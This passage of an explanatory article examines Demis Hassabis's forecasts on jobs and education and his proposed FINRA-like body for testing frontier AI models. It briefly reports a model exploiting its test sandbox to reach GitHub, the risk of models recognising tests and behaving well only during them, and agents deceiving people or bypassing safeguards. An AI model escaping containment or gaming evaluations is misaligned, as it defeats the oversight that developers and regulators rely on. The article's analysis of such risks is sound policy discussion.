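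In Athens three months later, he put more weight on "learning how to learn". He said people would have to keep learning throughout their careers because nobody could predict the world ten years ahead. AP reported that he also included the humanities among the traditional subjects worth studying. This is safer advice than naming a profession, but it gives an 18-year-old less help in choosing a degree.

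Hassabis was still defending technical degrees in 2026. At the lecture with Hall, he said programming had moved from machine code through C and Python and might next move to plain English. He also said, without citing a measurement, that people with deep technical knowledge would use AI tools ten times more effectively than people without it. He added that the time had come for humanities such as philosophy and economics. The transcript attributes that last remark to Hall, but TNW's *DeepMind's Hassabis says a STEM degree makes you 10x better with AI* attributes it to Hassabis, which fits the reference to a world after AGI that follows it.

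His most radical suggestion was to invert the classroom. Children would do their rote learning at home with an AI tutor that adjusted to their pace, and spend school time on projects, people skills, creativity and judgment. Hall liked the personal tutoring but pointed out that many children cannot study at home. Another problem is that children already use chatbots at home to take shortcuts with their homework, as Hassabis himself had said a moment earlier. Under his plan, they would do rote learning, the easiest part to fake, at home, where they have the least supervision.

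### What the data can test

His jobs forecast extends to sometime between 2030 and 2035, so figures from 2026 are an early check. They can show whether employers are cutting jobs that AI can do, and which workers are doing better or worse. Nobody can test his predictions about radical abundance or the lasting appeal of human nurses until something like AGI exists.

The best evidence on young workers comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent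 in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others, compared with 15 percent lower a year earlier.

Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent. Young workers fell behind mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and mainly because firms hired fewer of them. This drop in hiring resembles the start of the process Axios described, in which employers stop opening positions before they dismiss anyone, but it has not produced anything like 10 percent unemployment.

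It is uncertain how much of the gap AI caused. Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google, Hassabis's employer, blamed interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. But they do not claim to have measured AI's effect, and they acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of it predates ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller effect.

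Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in unemployment. They used the government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 with previous summers, and with older graduates and young people without degrees. When they also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking, the rate was nearly two percentage points higher but still had not risen significantly. The two results can both be right, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a shop is employed in Fairlie and Wu's data but missing from the exposed occupations in the payroll data. The shop job would not be the "new, even better" kind that Hassabis described to CNN.

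Layoff counts miss this kind of loss. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also include cuts that companies would have made anyway, since AI is a more flattering explanation than weak sales. Using a model, Goldman estimated the net loss in affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June.

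AI has also created jobs, though so far few are the kind Hassabis had in mind. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres has risen 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022. Much of this work is skilled, but it ends once the data centres are built.

Layoffs blamed on AI fell from a record 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The danger may not have passed, however. Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, and the bank forecasts that AI could displace one worker in 11 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Only a quarter of American workplaces were using AI when Goldman published its note in December.

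The payroll data offer some support for the claim that AI supercharges skilled people. In occupations where people mainly use AI to complement their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. But the data don't measure output, so they cannot show whether anyone has become ten times as productive.

The same data give students some reason to doubt his advice to take a technical degree. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, reports that young people lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on knowledge acquired through practice. A degree in mathematics or computer science provides plenty of textbook knowledge, but graduates usually get the practice from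 a first job, which has become harder to find. Hassabis's advice to experiment with the tools may be more useful for now. But a student who began a four-year degree in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2030, after the latest date he gave for AGI that October.

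## The call for international rules

Hassabis called for international cooperation on AI at SXSW London but did not say what countries should agree on. Thirteen months later, he published a plan for an American standards body that would test the most capable models before release. In October 2026, he told the Wall Street Journal that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". These positions conflict less than they seem to, but the plan offers weak protection against some of the dangers that worry him most.

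### The argument on stage

Hassabis said that every country would end up using AI, and that many were already doing the research or hosting the data centres, so rules would mean little unless countries worked together. He did not explain why, but the reason is fairly clear. If one country bans a dangerous kind of model, a developer can build it in another, and people can use it from almost anywhere.

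He had made the same case at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, where he told Axios that cooperation seemed "very difficult for the world to do" and added, "Just look at climate." The comparison makes sense because a country that holds back on emissions or AI bears the burden itself while everyone shares the benefit.

At SXSW he also asked for "smart, adaptable regulation", which The Star quotes him as saying should "adapt to where the technology ends up going". A law that lists AI's dangerous abilities in 2025 could miss those of 2027, so he presumably wanted regulators to be able to change the requirements quickly. Quick changes are hard to make by international agreement, since governments often take years to negotiate a treaty and years more to amend it. They could agree to let a technical body revise the details, but he does not seem to have proposed this that day.

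Some coverage makes Hassabis's position sound more specific than it was. Jackson wrote that Hassabis wanted to avoid both sweeping regulation and a patchwork of rules that would be costly for technology companies, citing copyright laws that differ between countries as an example. This is Jackson's interpretation, not a quotation, and it makes a remark about governing AI sound like a complaint about compliance costs. No report of the talk has Hassabis saying who would set the standards, which models they would cover, or what would happen to a company or country that ignored them.

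### Misuse, loss of control and a dropped pledge

He was clearer about the dangers in his separate CNN interview. He worried that a bad actor "could repurpose those same technologies for a harmful end", and he wanted to keep powerful systems away from such people while still letting others do "amazing things" with them. Eadicicco and Stewart gave a current example, an FBI warning about hackers who had used AI-generated voice messages to impersonate US officials. Hassabis also worried that developers lacked the guardrails to control sophisticated autonomous models.

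These dangers need different rules. Governments can reduce misuse by limiting who gets access to a model. But an autonomous system that escapes control is dangerous even if all its users are honest, so rules to prevent an escape have to cover how developers build and test the system.

According to CNN, Hassabis wanted an international agreement on the fundamentals of how people should use AI "for the good use cases". He hoped the need for one would become "more clear to the world" as AI improved.

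Governments had recently failed to agree on a less demanding declaration at the Paris summit. AFP counted 58 signatories to its call for closer coordination on AI governance, including China, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain refused to sign, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative sector". Critics had already complained that the text contained no enforceable commitments.

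In the same month, Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. CNN mentioned this alongside Hassabis's remarks but quoted no comment from him about it. When he joined Google, Hassabis had obtained a promise that nobody would use DeepMind's AI for military purposes. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* reports that ten years later the promise no longer held and Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the American and Israeli militaries, among others.

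It was awkward for Hassabis to ask the world to agree on good uses of AI when his own employer had just stopped ruling out two of the most disputed uses. That doesn't make his call for an agreement insincere. If anything, it supports the call, because it shows how easily a company can withdraw a promise that only it enforces.

### The plan of July 2026

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis called for minimum standards, which is less ambitious than a full set of common rules. That spring at Stanford, he wanted regulation to be "fleet-footed", as McDowell reports, and worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories.

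Events in Washington then made regulation more likely. On 2 June 2026, exactly a year after the SXSW talk, President Trump signed an executive order requiring agencies to set up a voluntary system for giving the government access to models before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The same month, an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

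On 14 July, Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States create a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private nonprofit, but it reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency that can veto its rules (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The AI industry would mostly fund the new body.

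The body would set score thresholds on a group of benchmarks and update them regularly. Any model that reached the thresholds would count as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer let people download it. Weaker models would be exempt. The tests would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and check whether AI agents tried to deceive people or bypass safeguards. They would therefore cover both dangers he had described to CNN.

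Hassabis suggested updating the tests about every three months at first, which partly specifies what "adaptable" would mean. The body would first develop the tests with the laboratories, and eventually write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

Enforcement would come in stages. At first, laboratories would voluntarily share models "up to 30 days before release". *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as at least 30 days, but Hassabis's wording sets no minimum and, read literally, would let a laboratory hand over a model the day before launch. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories.

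Hassabis did not say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory, or what penalty a company would face for releasing a model that failed. He told Axios that independent members would have a majority on the board, but the essay says only that it would include independent experts. He wanted the body to be running "before year-end".

A contributor to Lawfare proposed a FINRA for AI in April, and Google published its own version in June, before Hassabis made the idea central to his essay. He presented the essay as a personal statement, but the proposal was already close to his employer's policy.

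### Supporters and critics

The plan won praise from people who rarely agree. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, as did Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and now runs Microsoft's AI division. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser and usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, had asked the US Senate in 2023 for testing before release. He welcomed the plan in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI* as "Good news, for once", provided the tests were transparent and independent.

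The plan may have won some of this agreement because it would require little at first. The laboratories could refuse to take part, and they would pay for their own regulator. Kahn points out that this arrangement was also the most likely to get Trump's approval. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepted the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary reviews but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory ones, with independent audits. His criticism seems the most useful, because the July plan depends on tests becoming compulsory but gives no date for that change.

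FINRA's own record is another reason for caution. Kahn reports that in its first year with the power to label high-risk brokerages as restricted, FINRA labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. An AI regulator funded by a handful of laboratories could find it even harder to be strict with them.

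Cato Institute (2026) raised the opposite concern. It described how the Securities and Exchange Commission had gradually taken more control over the private bodies it supervises, so that the government increasingly decided their rules. The industry could have too much influence in the early years and politicians too much later.

Large companies might also benefit from the rules. Axios noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated review, whereas start-ups and open-source developers do not. Hassabis's exemption for weaker models addresses part of this objection, but a small company would lose the exemption as soon as it built a model good enough to compete.

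A reader of Marcus's post pointed out that developers who know the tests in advance can train models to recognise a test and behave well during it, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. Secret tests would make that harder, but they would also make it harder for outsiders to check that the regulator was being fair. Marcus's demand for transparency therefore conflicts to some extent with Hassabis's plan to keep the tests secret.

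Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that within three days of the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal. Hassabis was due in Washington the following week to lobby for his plan, according to Claims Journal's reprint of the Bloomberg story, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). In early September the administration was still only "reportedly considering" such a body, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). That left less than four months to meet Hassabis's target.

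### An American body for an international problem

In June 2025 Hassabis said that only international cooperation would be meaningful, but his later plan began with one country, the United States. Kellerman, in *AI*, concluded that Hassabis thought it better to start in one country than not to start at all. Hassabis still wanted shared international standards and hoped that the American system would become the basis for them.

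A compulsory American test would have some effect abroad, because foreign companies would have to pass it to sell to Americans. Kahn compares it to the US Food and Drug Administration, whose decisions on medicines many other countries follow in practice. But a government that built a model for its own army would not need to sell it in America, so it could ignore the test. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* doubted that China would heed an American body, and reported that China had called for a global organisation open to all countries.

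Downloadable models are a bigger problem for the plan. Hassabis warned Axios that within 18 months, by about January 2028, open-source models beyond any government's control could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities. His rules would cover such models in principle. But if a foreign developer published one without taking the test, anyone could copy it, and barring the developer from the American market would not get the copies back. Hassabis had worried about this kind of misuse in London, and preventing it is the part of his plan that most needs the international agreement he could not get.

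Testing before release would also come too late for some failures of control. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had spent an hour during internal testing finding and exploiting weaknesses in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, so that it could post a result on the code-sharing site GitHub. Kahn described the case in the same newsletter as the FINRA proposal. A review in the last month before launch could easily have missed it, because the model was already running inside the company. Hassabis wanted laboratories to maintain strong internal security, but the July plan only encourages this.

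The heads of two other laboratories had proposed different forms of regulation. Axios reports that Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the aviation regulator, that could block releases from its first day. Altman proposed an American-led international forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify both countries and companies. Altman's proposal is closer to what Hassabis had asked for at SXSW, while Amodei's would be stricter at the start. Hassabis's proposal was probably the easiest to set up quickly, which matters if AGI is only a few years away.

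### "Wrong regulation is worse than no regulation"

Hassabis's October remark to the Wall Street Journal sounds like a retreat from this position. In a longer version that 程 gives in Chinese, Hassabis says it is completely wrong to regulate something people do not yet fully understand, because the rules will almost inevitably be bad. In July he had used the same lack of understanding to argue for urgent action, writing that progress was "outpacing our understanding of the technology" and that this called for public policy.

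The two statements are compatible if in October he was objecting to detailed laws and not to testing. A test can be useful before anyone fully understands a model, because its purpose is to find out what the model can do. His plan also makes nothing compulsory until the tests have proved reliable. 澎湃新闻 reports that in the same interview he said it was not enough to discuss risks without offering workable solutions, which suggests he wanted governments to do something.

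The remark is doubtful as a generalization, though, because whether a bad rule is worse than none depends on how much harm each would do. If a regulator wrongly held back a harmless model for 30 days, its developer would lose a month of sales. If no regulator existed and a model helped someone make a biological weapon, the harm could be permanent. Other regulation can do more damage than a short test before release, for instance by stopping useful medical research for years.

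About a week before the remark appeared, Hassabis had warned at a summit in Dublin that the industry was heading for a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raised their safety standards. Kanchwala thought the two statements were hard to reconcile. The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) reports that Hassabis wanted a balance between regulating AI and seizing its opportunities. But by then he was forecasting AGI in two or three years, so if governments wait until they understand the technology well, AGI may arrive first.

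### Guardrails and limits in November 2026

The cooperation Hassabis had thought so difficult made a little progress in November 2026, when Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen. The United States took part this time, whereas it had not joined the 58 countries that agreed on a text in Paris. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". He gave no details, so laboratories have nothing to comply with. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which at least addresses Hassabis's worry about autonomous systems.

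On 30 November OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Laboratories would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before going past each limit, and the limits would change over time. The proposal went further than Hassabis's in one respect, because it included stopping points from the start. He would test models for particular dangers and slow development only if necessary.

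Such limits need a measure of ability that laboratories cannot easily manipulate. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. Hassabis's plan has a similar weakness, because a laboratory that wanted to avoid testing could train a model to score just below the frontier threshold. He expected companies to want the frontier label, which he told Axios would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". That prestige may appeal to companies trying to attract customers, but it gives a military laboratory no reason to take part.
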